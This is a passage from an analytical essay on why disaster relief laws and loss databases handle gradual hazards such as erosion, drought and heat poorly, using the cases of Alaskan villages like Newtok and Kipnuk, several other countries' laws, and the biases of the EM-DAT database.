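On 24 December 2016 the village council president, Paul Charles, requested a major disaster declaration for periodic flooding, persistent erosion and permafrost degradation, beginning on 1 January 2006 "and continuing". President Barack Obama refused the request on 18 January 2017. FEMA explained in its *Preliminary Damage Assessment Report* (2020) that it could not estimate the cost because the damage was not associated with "a specific and identifiable incident or incident period". It therefore recorded zero affected homes and a cost of $0.00 for aid to households.

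The zeros reflect the missing dates and are a poor measure of conditions in the village. FEMA's cost indicator that year was $1.43 per resident, or about $1 million for a state of roughly 710,000 people. Newtok could probably have shown more damage than that if FEMA had accepted a ten-year incident period. The council could instead have named one bad storm, but each storm had probably done only a small part of the damage.

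Michigan Public (2017) reported FEMA's position that disaster relief is not meant for gradual effects of climate change such as erosion and thaw. The agency had a reasonable point about the purpose of the aid as well as the dates, because most Stafford Act aid pays for damage that has already happened and Newtok wanted to move before the river reached it. But the village had few alternatives. Its relocation coordinator, Romy Cadiente, told KTOO (2017) that he had seen a disaster declaration as the best chance of getting the tens of millions of dollars the village needed.

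Two weeks later, Donald Trump refused a similar request from Kivalina, a village on an eroding island in the Chukchi Sea. Its council had asked for help with storms, flooding and "persistent erosion" over an ongoing period. According to FEMA's *Preliminary Damage Assessment Report* (2020) on Kivalina, the council had not identified damage to any eligible facility, which makes this case a weaker test of the law.

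### Programs that do not require a disaster

Villages can apply to more than 30 federal programs that might help them, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found most of these hard for villages to use. Federal agencies budgeted about $200 million for resilience in Alaska Native villages in fiscal years 2016 to 2020. Even if all of it had gone to the 70 most threatened villages, they would have received an average of less than $3 million each.

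GAO found in 2003 that two rules often kept villages from qualifying for erosion and flood projects. A project's expected cost could not exceed its benefits, and the village usually had to pay a share. A $30 million sea wall protecting $15 million worth of buildings would fail the cost-benefit test, while the same wall would easily pass if it protected a town with $100 million of property. Even if the village's wall passed, a 25 percent share would be $7.5 million, or about $20,000 for each of Newtok's 374 residents, more than 40 percent of whom lived below the poverty line. The cost-benefit test works against any small settlement where building is expensive, though it is a sensible way to spread a limited budget.

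No one was in charge of the whole problem. GAO's *Alaska Native Villages* (2009) raised the idea of a lead federal agency for relocation. Fifteen years later, the Alaska Native Tribal Health Consortium (ANTHC, 2024) was still asking Congress for a "whole-of-government" framework that would give each agency a specific role. Without such a framework, a village has to persuade one agency to build houses where another has not yet agreed to build a school or an airstrip.

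Small villages have few staff to write applications. In October 2017, Alaska's emergency management agency declined to forward Newtok's request for FEMA money to buy out more than a dozen at-risk homes. The application lacked key elements, and the state said it had no time to fix them, according to the Associated Press article *Newtok's request for disaster funding blocked* (2017).

Newtok eventually moved, using a patchwork of state and federal funds. The first families reached the new site, Mertarvik, in 2019 and the last in 2024. The relocation took nearly 30 years from the first proposal for a land exchange and remains the only full-scale climate-driven relocation in Alaska, according to KNBA's *Halong* (2026). The community still needed emergency supplies after the move. In May 2026 Newtok was among 16 communities that shared $4 million worth of heating fuel, drinking water and firewood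 from the federal Bureau of Indian Affairs, although late barges and a hard winter had also caused shortages in villages that had not moved.

The best example of federal money awarded without a specific event is the $16 million that the Bureau of Indian Affairs gave the coastal village of Chefornak for severe erosion, thaw and failing infrastructure, as reported in KYUK's *BIA distributes $20M to villages facing supply shortages, infrastructure needs* (2026). Chefornak can use it to relocate at-risk homes, deal with unsafe structures and rebuild its barge landing. The bureau named no storm, but it called the money emergency funding, and other villages cannot rely on a single award as a rule for claiming the same.

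Kivalina got part of its move funded through a court case, which is even harder to repeat. The court found that Alaska had underfunded rural, mostly Indigenous schools, and the remedy included a new school for Kivalina, for which legislators set aside $43 million. The school opened on safer ground inland, at the end of a new eight-mile road.

### What a storm released

The remnants of Typhoon Halong struck on 11 and 12 October 2025. The storm killed at least three people, destroyed more than 150 homes and forced about 1,500 people to evacuate, Monet reports. Kipnuk and Kwigillingok suffered most. In Kipnuk, the storm damaged or destroyed 90 percent of the buildings, and nearly all of the 974 residents left. In Kwigillingok, which had 374 people, more than 40 homes drifted away.

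Governor Mike Dunleavy declared a state disaster on 8 October 2025, when the run of storms began. He widened it on 16 October to cover Halong, according to the state's announcement, *Governor Dunleavy amends disaster declaration to include additional areas* (Zidek, 2025). Trump declared a major disaster for damage between 8 and 13 October on 22 October, nine days after that period ended (FEMA, 2026). Joe Biden had acted about as quickly after Typhoon Merbok hit the same coast in September 2022.

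After a storm, the federal government agreed to cover all relief costs for 90 days and immediately released $25 million, National Fisherman reported. For those 90 days, villages did not face the cost share that had kept them out of the prevention programs.

By September 2026, FEMA had committed more than $75 million to households and $8.6 million to public works, according to *Alaskans still have time to appeal FEMA denials for disaster assistance* (Smith, 2026). A month later, KNBA reported that payments to people affected by the storm totaled more than $100 million. Even $75 million is over a third of what federal agencies had budgeted over five years for resilience in all of Alaska's Native villages.

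Some decisions were slow even when there was a distinct event. Kipnuk's tribe applied for its own declaration in January 2026 and received it on 29 May (Erickson 2026, *FEMA approves tribal disaster declaration for Kipnuk*). The village already had one for a storm on 16 to 18 August 2024, according to Safeguard Properties' *Archives For* page on Kipnuk, which relays FEMA notices. Kipnuk has therefore qualified twice for individual storms, but the thaw and erosion between them did not count toward a declaration.

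FEMA also refused Alaska's request to replace 219 severely damaged homes, for reasons the state said were unclear. Replacing each home could cost more than $1 million, for a total of more than $219 million. The state's appeal was still pending in mid-November 2026.

### Repairing a village that voted to leave

By law, FEMA money can only restore damaged property to its pre-storm condition, according to KNBA's *Kipnuk's rebuild nears new milestone a year after Halong* (2026). In March 2026, 92 percent of Kipnuk's voters chose to move the village to higher ground. Both Kipnuk and Kwigillingok have selected possible sites but still need to acquire the land and work out barge access and new schools. Kipnuk's tribal president, Daniel Paul, told KNBA, "Rebuild first and then relocate later."

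Construction crews have spent the year dragging houses back to their old foundations and replacing wet insulation. On 18 November 2026, another storm pushed water into Kipnuk but did no damage, and residents had time to tie down the building materials (KDLG, *No damage reported in Kipnuk after Bering Sea storm brings high water*, 2026). Newtok's move took decades, so repairs still make sense for families who need a house this winter. But if Kipnuk relocates, someone will have to pay for many of the same homes again.

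Hazard mitigation grants are the form of Stafford Act aid most likely to help a village relocate, but they were still "under review" when Kipnuk received its own disaster declaration (FEMA, 2026).

Kwigillingok voted to relocate several years ago, before the storm, and in 2022 FEMA accepted the village into BRIC, the agency's main pre-disaster program, to select a site. The village then applied for a feasibility study, but FEMA cancelled BRIC in the spring of 2025. "This is like, a year and a half of work all down the drain," Evon said in KNBA's *FEMA is reopening a disaster management program* (2026). A federal judge ruled the cancellation unlawful, and in March 2026 FEMA reopened the program with $1 billion. It now favours projects that are ready to build and no longer funds phased projects, planning or technical assistance, which Kwigillingok had needed. Even without the cancellation,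 the village would have been in Halong's path, because a study begun in early 2025 could not have moved anyone by October. But the cancellation may have lost the village time that it needs now. Loginova (2026) reports in *A Year After Floodwaters Swept Away an Alaskan Native Village* that work on both rebuilding and relocation had stalled by the end of October 2026.

Lawmakers have mostly responded with requests. In May 2026 the Alaska House urged the governor to develop a relocation framework, and Senator Lisa Murkowski asked for better-coordinated federal help, as reported in KYUK's *In Alaska House and US Senate, impassioned pleas to help two storm-ravaged* (2026). Kwigillingok has also joined other tribes in asking the US Supreme Court to let lawsuits over climate damage proceed against oil companies. Kivalina filed such a suit in 2008 and lost. Winning such a suit would not require a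 declared disaster, but the Supreme Court's decision is not due until 2027.

### Cost and remoteness as the rival explanation

Cost and distance, rather than the lack of a sudden event, could explain much of the delay. Crews in Kipnuk hauled lumber by snowmobile from Bethel, more than 100 miles away, and planes are the only consistent way in. Heavy work also depends on the season, since some houses can be moved only when the ground is frozen. Newtok's failed buyout application suggests that a staff shortage can keep a village from getting money that is already available. The strongest evidence is that Kipnuk and Kwigillingok had an undisputed event, with deaths and exact dates, and still have no money to relocate, while Newtok moved without a disaster declaration.

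Cost and remoteness cannot explain why the president refused aid to Newtok but approved it for Typhoon Halong. Kipnuk is just as hard to reach and as expensive to build in, yet households on that coast received tens of millions of dollars within a year. FEMA said it refused Newtok because there had been no incident, and it did not go on to consider the cost.

The comparison is imperfect because Halong displaced about four times as many people as lived in Newtok and killed some of them, so a president might have responded faster to it under any law. Different presidents also made the decisions, almost nine years apart. Dunleavy's record shows a similar contrast. As a state senator, he tried to delay or reduce the money for Kivalina's school and questioned the "whole Kivalina concept". As governor, he called Halong an "act of God" and sought federal aid within days. This comparison is also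 imperfect, because the school would have used state money and the storm aid was mostly federal.

The two explanations probably apply to different decisions. Newtok could not get disaster relief because no single event had caused its losses. Kipnuk and Kwigillingok are now being kept from relocating by cost, remoteness and the rule that aid must restore what was there before. If Congress dropped the event requirement but kept the restoration rule, a village like Newtok could get money to repair houses on a riverbank that was losing 70 feet a year, but not to move them.

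## How other countries' disaster laws treat gradual hazards

FEMA refused Newtok's request because the village could not name a specific incident. Other countries' disaster laws also exclude some hazards, but the exclusions differ from country to country, and some have little to do with speed. This suggests that they depend largely on how each law is drafted. If gradual hazards were by nature unfit for disaster law, countries would probably exclude the same ones. But even laws that include slow hazards tend to require an event or a date somewhere in their procedures.

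### South Africa's "progressive or sudden" disasters

South Africa's *Disaster Management Act, 2002* defines a disaster as a "progressive or sudden, widespread or localised, natural or human-caused occurrence". It must cause or threaten death, injury, disease, damage or significant disruption, and be more than the people affected can handle with their own resources. A situation like Newtok's would fit this definition well, because the river advanced progressively, it threatened homes, and the 374 residents could not pay for a new town.

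The procedure suits slow hazards less well than the definition does. It begins when "a disastrous event occurs or threatens to occur". The National Disaster Management Centre then decides whether the event is a disaster and classifies it as local, provincial or national, which determines the level of government with primary responsibility. The word "event" may cause few problems, since a court would probably interpret it in light of the broader definition. The default classification could matter more, because every disaster counts as local until the centre decides otherwise. If a drought began in one municipality and spread slowly, that municipality would be in charge during the early months, when preventive measures are cheapest. The centre can reclassify the drought later, but someone has to notice that it is no longer local.

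If existing laws and plans are inadequate for a national disaster, a minister can declare a national state of disaster. This allows the government to regulate evacuation, traffic, emergency purchasing and alcohol sales. The declaration lapses after three months unless the minister extends it, one month at a time, so covering a four-year drought would take 45 extensions. This is a reasonable limit on coercive powers, and it should hinder drought relief less than it appears to, because the Act says the national executive must manage a national disaster whether or not the minister declares a state of disaster.

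Other duties in South Africa apply even when there is no disaster. Under amendments in force since May 2016, national departments must map the communities and households at risk, develop early warnings, and indicate how they will invest in adapting to climate change. However, the Act does not apply to an occurrence that other national legislation can deal with effectively, if the minister has identified that legislation in an official notice. A government could therefore try to keep drought out of the disaster system by leaving it to water or farming law.

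### India's list of notified disasters

India's Disaster Management Act also defines disaster broadly, as any "catastrophe, mishap, calamity or grave occurrence" beyond a community's capacity to cope. But until 2026 the funds that pay for immediate relief covered only 12 categories of hazard: cyclone, drought, earthquake, fire, flood, tsunami, hailstorm, landslide, avalanche, cloudburst, pest attack, and frost and cold waves.

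This list did not sort hazards by speed. It included drought, which usually takes months to develop, but left out lightning, one of the most sudden hazards. Lightning killed 2,887 people in India in 2022, almost 36 percent of all recorded deaths from natural hazards, according to the Sixteenth Finance Commission's *Report for 2026-31*. The list also included cold waves but not heatwaves, although officials can identify both by several days of unusual temperatures.

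The list came from successive finance commissions, which advise on how India's central government should share money with the states. In *Heatwave as a National Disaster* (2024), a reply to two members of parliament, the Ministry of Home Affairs explained why the Fifteenth Finance Commission had declined to expand the list. The commission considered most of the hazards that states had proposed to be specific to certain states or regions, and thought they could be hard to quantify because their severity would vary by region. This difficulty does apply to heat, but it also applies to cold and drought, which were already on the list.

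Indian states could spend up to 10 percent of their annual disaster response fund on disasters they had notified locally. Eleven states had notified heatwaves, so they could use this money for heat relief. In those states, the family of someone killed by a heatwave could receive 400,000 rupees, the same as for a death in a nationally notified disaster.

For a bereaved family seeking one of these payments, whether their state had notified heatwaves probably mattered more than the 10 percent limit. States reported 3,798 deaths from heat or sunstroke between 2018 and 2022, so paying 400,000 rupees for each would have cost about 1.5 billion rupees. Ten percent of the response funds recommended for 2026–31 is about 164 billion rupees. That money would also have to cover other local disasters, and medical care and drinking water would add to the cost of heat relief.

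The Sixteenth Finance Commission recommended adding heatwaves and lightning to the national list, citing their rising frequency, severity and impact. The government agreed. In August 2026 a minister told parliament that the new list would apply for 2026–31, according to Hindustan Times' *Heatwaves, lightning now a natural calamity in NDRF protocol, says Centre* (2026). Shagun's *India updates disaster list to include heatwaves and lightning* (2026) reports that states no longer have to fit heat relief into the 10 percent allowance and can turn to the national response fund as a backup. The government had previously treated heatwaves as a local phenomenon for states to address, according to The New Indian Express' *India officially recognises heatwaves, lightning as disasters to unlock relief funds* (2026).

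India was therefore able to include heat by changing its guidelines, without first finding a single national measure of severity. But the change does not make heat deaths easier to trace. Between 1 March and 26 July 2026, officials recorded 4,853 cases of heatstroke and only 20 confirmed deaths. At the 2024 rate, compensation for those 20 deaths would total 8 million rupees nationwide. If a death certificate does not mention heat, the family may receive no compensation.

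### Le Signal and the French coast

French law does not exclude all gradual damage. For example, insurance pays for houses that crack as clay soil shrinks. If certain natural hazards seriously threaten a property, the state can also expropriate it before the building collapses and compensate the owners from a prevention fund known as the Barnier fund. These hazards include ground movements and subsidence caused by an underground cavity, but not dune erosion.

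Le Signal, an apartment block at Soulac-sur-Mer on the Atlantic coast, was at risk of collapse because the dune in front of it was eroding. The authorities barred the owners from their homes but did not expropriate them. Four years later the owners still had no settlement, and a Sénat committee called their situation Kafkaesque. The committee criticized the state for letting matters get worse because it wanted to avoid setting a precedent for the use of the fund.

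The owners' association challenged the expropriation rule in court. The Conseil constitutionnel, which reviews whether French statutes are compatible with constitutional rights, upheld the rule on 6 April 2018 (*Décision n° 2018-698 QPC*, 2018). Lambert, Stahl and Bernard (2019) explain that lawmakers could therefore exclude dune erosion without violating the principle of equality. The rule refers to a "foreseeable risk" of ground movements (Conseil constitutionnel, *Commentaire Décision n° 2018-698 QPC*, 2018). The risk to Le Signal was also foreseeable, but it came from dune erosion, which the rule did not list.

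Speed does not explain why the law treats these hazards differently. The Sénat committee described the erosion at Le Signal as rapid, while an underground cavity can weaken for years before the ground gives way. Both can end with a building collapsing on a particular day.

Cost is a more plausible explanation, because long stretches of coast are eroding and owners elsewhere would expect the same treatment as those at Le Signal. That is a legitimate worry for a prevention fund, although France accepted a large and growing bill for clay shrinkage. The two schemes are not strictly comparable, because policyholders pay a surcharge for the insurance, which covers damage that has already occurred. Even so, they show that French lawmakers chose which gradual losses to cover. The ruling established that they were allowed to make that choice but did not settle whether it was fair to the owners.

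After the constitutional ruling, the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, still had to rule on the owners' claim for compensation, a deputy noted in a question published by the Assemblée nationale. He asked the government to resolve the case urgently and welcomed work on a law to prepare for coastal erosion across the country. A separate law could set its own budget and rates of compensation, so helping one building would not commit the Barnier fund to paying for the whole coast.

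### A later starting date in the EU

The European Union extended its Solidarity Fund to drought in 2014, as EU Monitor's *Regulation 2002/2012* explains. The usual 12-week application period runs from the first damage. In a drought, that might be a failed crop, a dry well or dead grass, and it may go unrecorded.

For gradual disasters, the EU Solidarity Fund's regulation counts the application deadline from the date when the authorities first took official action or declared a state of emergency. Spending becomes eligible for aid from the same date. The EU has in effect replaced the physical start of the disaster with an administrative date that officials can look up in their own records. A later date gives the state more time to document its damage but excludes what it spent earlier. The rule leaves the damage threshold unchanged, so a drought that does moderate harm every year may still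 not qualify.

Cyprus applied successfully to the EU Solidarity Fund for a drought combined with fires in 2016. *Beneficiary States of the EU Solidarity Fund Interventions since 2002* (2025) puts the damage at €181.0 million and the aid at €7.3 million, about 4 percent of the damage. The case shows that drought losses can lead to a payment, but it is weak evidence for slow hazards because the combined total doesn't show whether the drought would have qualified alone. The table also dates the combined disaster to June 2016, which doesn't reflect the drought's gradual onset.

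In 2024, the European Commission received ten eligible applications, all within 12 weeks of the first damage, so no state needed the special deadline. The Commission approved a total of €1.14 billion in support. One year is too short to judge how useful the rule is, especially for a hazard as irregular as drought. But a state may have little reason to use the special deadline if it can get money more easily after a flood.

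### The UK's separate analysis of chronic risks

The United Kingdom assesses gradual risks separately from acute ones. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (July 2025) covers 26 medium- to long-term risks under seven themes, including technology, the environment and the economy. It complements the National Risk Register, which covers the most serious acute risks. In reply to a question about climate tipping points, the minister Dan Jarvis described acute risks as "discrete events requiring an emergency response" that are likely to occur within two to five years (Cabinet Office, *Climate Change*, 2025).

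It is sensible to analyze gradual and sudden hazards separately because emergency planners need scenarios with a definite scale, such as the number of people to evacuate after a flood. Inventing a single worst day for a problem like reliance on global supply chains would be artificial. A separate analysis lets officials describe how such a problem develops over many years.

However, the chronic analysis seems to have little force of its own. The UK Government calls it an "important resource" for policymakers and people who work on resilience, but mentions neither a duty to act on the 26 risks nor a budget for doing so in its published summary. According to Jarvis, officials who review the acute register do consider whether chronic trends could change the likelihood or impact of its risks. Coastal erosion could therefore affect emergency plans by making a storm surge more dangerous. But the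 loss of a few metres of land each year without a major storm would not fit the register's definition of an acute risk.

The government still publishes the acute register separately, with a new edition in 2026. The chronic analysis is an improvement on a law that leaves out gradual harm altogether, because it gives officials a shared account of what is getting worse. However, it does not specify how bad a risk has to become before someone must respond.

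### The draft treaty on disasters

Governments are now negotiating a treaty on protecting people in disasters, and they could face the same choice between broad and event-based definitions. They are starting from draft articles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2016. The commission defined a disaster as a "calamitous event or series of events" with serious consequences for people, property or the environment.

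"Series of events" can cover slow hazards more easily than "event" alone. A government could present a drought as a series of failed rainy seasons, or Newtok's losses as a series of storms and riverbank collapses. Sea-level rise is harder to describe this way because it is continuous, although the floods it makes more frequent could form a series. "Calamitous" could also cause disputes if each small loss is tolerable and only the total is severe. Negotiators could avoid some of these problems by adding "progressive or sudden", as in the South African Act, or by referring to slow-onset disasters, as the Sendai Framework does.

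The General Assembly decided in 2024 that states should conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2027, according to the United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal) — 80th session*. Governments had until the end of 2025 to propose amendments, and the Platform on Disaster Displacement reports a second deadline of 15 May 2026. In April 2026 a working group met to combine the commission's articles and the governments' proposals into one text. The group's chair described this text as the basis for negotiation, according to a United Nations transcript.

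The negotiating conference will meet in Manila from 25 January to 12 February 2027 and may meet for two more weeks in August, according to the United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal) — 81st session*. The definition could therefore still change. Broader wording would make it harder for a state to argue that the treaty does not apply to a drought or the gradual loss of a coast, but the practical effect would depend on the duties that negotiators attach to the definition.

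## What disaster loss databases leave out

Researchers, journalists and UN agencies that compare disasters across countries often rely on the Emergency Events Database (EM-DAT). The Centre for Research on the Epidemiology of Disasters (CRED) at Belgium's University of Louvain has run it since 1988, and it now lists more than 27,000 disasters from 1900 onward. Staff record harm only when they can link it to a disaster with a date, a country and a minimum size, which is harder to do for a drought than for a flood.

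### How a disaster gets into EM-DAT

EM-DAT includes a disaster only if it meets one of the tests in its *Entry Criteria*: at least ten people dead or missing, at least 100 people affected, or a call for international help or an emergency declaration. According to Delforge, Wathelet and colleagues in *EM-DAT*, CRED's staff collect figures from news agencies, UN bodies, the Red Cross, reinsurers and others, and keep an entry private until it meets a criterion and has at least two separate sources.

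An emergency declaration is one of the grounds for recording an event in EM-DAT. If a country's law makes it hard to declare an emergency for a slow hazard, the hazard is less likely to be recorded on this basis, and people may take the missing entries as evidence that it seldom does much harm. EM-DAT's *General Definitions and Concepts* also favours sudden disasters, since it describes a disaster as "an unforeseen and often sudden event" that makes a request for outside help necessary.

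An event can still qualify under the other two criteria. Newtok had well over 100 residents, so its erosion could have qualified on the number of people affected if two sources had reported it as a disaster. But those numbers often come from organizations that provide relief. Of the Red Cross reports that CRED uses, 90 percent give a figure for people affected. Without a declaration or an appeal, there may be no relief operation, and so no one responsible for counting the people affected.

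EM-DAT's data feed into INFORM, an index for comparing disaster risk between countries, so a country whose heatwaves and droughts go unrecorded may look safer than it is. Delforge and colleagues warn that incomplete data can distort how governments and donors allocate aid.

### Biases by hazard, size, date and place

CRED acknowledges in EM-DAT's *Specific Biases* that the database covers epidemics and extreme temperatures less well than other hazards, and that it misses drought deaths because sources overlook them as indirect. Drought is better represented in other measures, such as the number of people affected. Syria's drought affected more people than any other disaster in 2025, leaving 16.2 million in need of assistance, according to EM-DAT's *Earth, Wind & Fire* (2026). About 80 percent of all entries in the database lack figures for economic damage.

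The ten-death threshold excludes many small disasters, and their combined toll can be large. *Incompleteness of natural disaster data*, a statistical study of EM-DAT, found that the number of floods and landslides that kill at least a given number of people is roughly inversely proportional to that number. If 1,000 floods each killed at least one person, about 100 of them would kill at least ten, and about 10 would kill at least 100. That makes 900 floods with one to nine deaths, 90 with 10 to 99, and 9 with 100 to 999. Each group would account for between 1,900 and 2,300 deaths, but none of the 900 smallest floods would meet the death criterion. *Incompleteness of natural disaster data and its implications* (2024) offers some support for extending this pattern to such small disasters, but EM-DAT's data cannot confirm it.

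Reporting has also improved over time, which makes disasters look more frequent. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) counted 711 disasters in EM-DAT for the 1970s and 3,536 for 2000–2009, and presented this as a fivefold increase. Our World in Data's *Is the number of natural disasters increasing?* attributes at least part of the rise to better reporting and finds no clear increase since 2000. For the 1950s, EM-DAT has about as many floods and landslides that killed hundreds of people as ones that killed dozens, which is implausible unless most of the smaller ones went unrecorded. CRED strongly recommends excluding pre-2000 data from trend analyses. This is sound advice, but it leaves only about 25 years of data for detecting changes that may take much longer.

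Coverage varies by place too. Only 13 percent of the African disasters recorded between 2000 and 2019 have any figure for economic losses. CRED also points out that seven countries, including Japan, India and the United States, account for 32 percent of the 275 heatwaves recorded between 2000 and 2024. More than a quarter of the world's people live in those countries, so this is weaker evidence of uneven coverage than it seems.

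### Heat deaths in Africa and Europe

The low figures for sub-Saharan Africa are much harder to explain. In *Reconciling theory with the reality of African heatwaves*, Harrington and Otto (2020) found only two heatwaves recorded there since 1900. Their *Guest post* for Carbon Brief (2020) put the recorded deaths at 71. Over the last 40 years of that period, EM-DAT listed 83 heatwaves in Europe, with more than 140,000 deaths (University of Oxford, 2020).

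One of the heatwaves missing from EM-DAT lasted four months in early 1992, when temperatures across a large part of southern Africa were more than 3°C above average. It may not have looked like a heatwave because it lasted a whole season. European cities, by comparison, generally activate their heat plans when forecasters expect more than three hot days. The heat also coincided with a severe drought, which governments and aid agencies already knew how to recognize. Harrington and Otto add that aid groups with little connection to the weather services supply the reports in many low-income countries, whereas governments supply them in most rich countries.

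Europe has far better data, but its heat deaths still enter the databases late. For the summer of 2022, CRED's *Disasters Year in Review 2022* (2023) provisionally counted 16,305 deaths across Europe. The Jerusalem Post reported more than 20,000 excess deaths in France, Germany, Spain and Britain alone, based on official figures. In July 2023, researchers estimated more than 61,000 heat deaths in Europe, nearly four times CRED's first figure (ISGlobal's *Record-breaking Heat in the Summer of 2022 Caused more than 61,000 Deaths* (2023)). CRED later revised its data, and EM-DAT now shows almost 61,800 heatwave deaths worldwide for 2022, according to AFP's *Climate change fuels disasters, but deaths don't add up* (2026).

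CRED can correct its EM-DAT database, but it takes about a year to add heatwave deaths and publishes its annual report sooner than that. The report on 2025 uses data from 17 March 2026 and attributes 16,607 deaths worldwide to natural hazards. Europe's share is 0.2 percent, or about 33 people. Yet one study estimated 24,400 heat deaths in 854 European cities that summer, according to Down To Earth's *Heatwaves were the deadliest climate disasters in 2025, hitting poorest hardest*. That exceeds EM-DAT's provisional worldwide total for all natural hazards. CRED warns that many heat and drought deaths are still missing, but anyone who reads only the headline figure will conclude that the disasters of 2025 were mainly earthquakes, storms and floods.

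Much of the gap between recorded and estimated heat deaths outside Europe may never close. EM-DAT lists 66,825 heatwave deaths worldwide for 2024, and Reuters' *Europe had over 62,700 heat-related deaths in 2024, report finds* (2025) gives an almost equally large estimate for 32 European countries. If EM-DAT's total includes a similar figure for Europe, it includes only about 4,000 deaths from everywhere else. The Lancet Countdown, a research programme on climate and health, estimates that heat killed an average of 546,000 people a year between 2012 and 2021. Definitions probably explain part of the difference, because heat also kills people outside any recognized heatwave.

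### How excess mortality works

Most of these heat figures are statistical estimates, often of excess mortality, meaning the deaths that occurred minus those expected without the heat.

Suppose 620 people die in a city during a ten-day heatwave. Over the same ten days in the previous five years, the city had 490, 500, 580, 500 and 510 deaths. The average is 516, so the estimated toll is 104 excess deaths. But the year with 580 deaths also had a heatwave. If analysts leave that year out, the average falls to 500 and the estimated toll rises to 120. Both baselines are defensible, but lowering the baseline by 3 percent raises the estimated toll by 15 percent.

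The baseline matters even more when harm becomes routine. If the same heat killed the same number of people every summer, the five-year average would reach 620 and the excess would fall to zero. A moving baseline can similarly keep an alarm from going off while harm grows. Epidemiologists can avoid missing routine heat deaths by estimating how deaths vary with temperature and comparing hot days with mild ones. They still need reliable daily death counts, which many countries lack.

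Excess mortality can also show the toll of a slow-onset disaster. By one estimate, Somalia had around 71,100 excess deaths during 30 months of drought and famine between 2021 and 2024, about 40 percent of them among children under five. That is roughly 28,000 a year, well above the 16,607 deaths that CRED recorded for all natural hazards worldwide in 2025. The estimate doesn't show how many people the drought killed, because Somalia also had a long-running conflict. To separate the two causes, analysts would have to estimate how many people would have died in the conflict without the drought.

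### Dividing a drought into entries

EM-DAT records each disaster as one row per country, with a start and an end. If a drought lasts four years and covers three countries, staff could enter it as three rows, or as twelve if they treat each year as a separate disaster. The choice affects the totals. Suppose the drought affects 1 million people in one of the countries in the first year, then 2 million, 4 million and 3 million. Four annual entries would add up to 10 million, counting many people more than once. A single entry might give only the peak of 4 million.

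*Documenting drought-related disasters* (Below, Grover-Kopec and Dilley, 2007) reviewed 807 drought and 76 famine entries in EM-DAT from 1900 to 2004. It found that the database had handled start dates, end dates and multi-year droughts inconsistently, and it developed a standard method for recording them. The method makes entries easier to compare, but someone still has to choose a start date for each drought.

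The drought figures in CRED's annual report for 2022 include only droughts that began that year, so a drought that began in 2021 added nothing to the 2022 total, even if it did its worst damage in 2022.

Researchers can also define droughts from weather data alone. A study reported in Carbon Brief's *‘Multi-year’ droughts have become more frequent, drier and hotter* used an index of rainfall and potential evaporation to identify more than 13,000 multi-year droughts between 1980 and 2018. That is many times the number in EM-DAT, partly because a dry spell can count as a drought under the index without harming anyone.

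EM-DAT's *General Issues* explains that the database's sources have no universal rules for deciding when a disaster begins and ends, what area it covers, or how to calculate excess deaths. If a heatwave affects two neighbouring countries, one government may count deaths from wildfire smoke or drought and the other may not. CRED can choose between published figures, but it does not adjust them to a common method.

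### Databases with lower thresholds or none

National databases that use DesInventar include much smaller disasters than EM-DAT does and show where in a country the losses occurred. Governments use a version of DesInventar to help them report on the Sendai targets. However, contributions are voluntary, so coverage varies widely between countries and years.

UNDRR has developed a successor, DELTA Resilience, with the WMO and the UN Development Programme, and released a test version in June 2025. According to UNDRR's *DELTA Resilience*, the system has no minimum thresholds, and countries can record local, slow-onset and rapid-onset events in the same way. By October 2026, 35 countries were implementing it, 11 more were preparing to, and UNDRR was engaging with another 27. A country can take part by training staff or improving the platform it already has, so these numbers don't show how many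 have started to record losses from slow-onset events.

In March 2026 the UN also endorsed the Global Disaster-Related Statistics Framework, which gives governments common definitions and standards for disaster data. Waatea News' *United Nations adopts global framework to measure disaster risk and impacts* (2026) reports that the framework covers deaths, displacement, damage and economic losses, as well as people's exposure, vulnerability and capacity to cope. Including data beyond losses could help with slow hazards, because officials can count the people living on an eroding coast before any homes are lost. UNDRR designed DELTA to be consistent with the framework.

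EM-DAT may shut down. In EM-DAT's *2025* (2026), CRED announced the end of a grant from the US Agency for International Development that had supported the database for more than 20 years. According to Carbon Brief's *EM-DAT*, the agency had provided 90 percent of the database's funding, and more than 4,000 academics and students signed a letter asking governments, development banks and charities to step in. Reinsurers also keep global records but mostly do not make them public, and the annual death toll published by one of them, Munich Re, excludes droughts and heatwaves. Despite its flaws, EM-DAT is a much better source on slow hazards than what reinsurers publish.

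### Whether removing the threshold is enough

Removing the threshold helps with small disasters, because officials can use DELTA to record a flood that killed two people without waiting for a declaration or a larger toll. It helps less with gradual erosion like Newtok's, because DELTA links losses to records of hazardous events, which UNDRR defines by place and period. Officials would have to record the erosion as one long event, a new event each year, or a separate event for every storm.

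An arbitrary rule for what counts as one event does less harm in a loss database than in a relief law, because a database entry does not directly release money. Adding up the entries still gives a village's total recorded loss, provided that officials have not counted the same house twice. The number of events would mean little, because one village could have ten entries and its neighbour only one for the same loss of land.

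Linking losses to hazard records can also show where losses may have gone unrecorded. EM-DAT lists a heatwave only after someone reports deaths, affected people or an emergency, whereas a weather service can identify one from temperature readings alone. If a hazard catalogue had listed southern Africa's heat of 1992 with no deaths attached, researchers would at least have known where to look for them. But a weather service that defines a heatwave as a few exceptionally hot days could still overlook a hot season.

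Harm without a clear event is harder to include. DELTA is meant to use continuous monitoring to cover ecosystem damage from sea-level rise and ocean acidification. But UNDRR describes the method as comparing "post-event change" with a reference level, and it is unclear what would count as "post-event" while the sea is still rising.

Ordinary statistics may be more useful than a disaster database for such harm, because governments can collect them continuously. With daily deaths and temperatures, epidemiologists can estimate the toll of a whole summer without deciding when a heatwave began. Delforge and colleagues therefore recommend registering deaths more widely and improving access to health data. Harrington and Otto propose that local researchers, hospitals and epidemiologists identify the effects of heat, building on pilot projects in Ghana and the Gambia. Reliable registers take years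 to build and do not explain why deaths are rising, but they can show the increase even if nobody has declared a disaster.

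## News coverage, voters and disaster relief

A death register can reveal a slow-onset crisis, but officials and donors still have to decide to fund a response. Research on television news and elections helps explain why they fund relief for some disasters and not others.

In May 1999 a storm in India killed 278 people and affected 40,000. On the same day, a student shot and wounded six classmates at a high school near Atlanta. US television networks covered the shooting but not the storm, and the storm's victims received no American aid. About a year earlier, when there was less competing news, the networks had covered an Indian storm of similar size. Two days after that coverage, the US ambassador declared a disaster, and the victims received American aid.

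### Testing whether coverage causes relief

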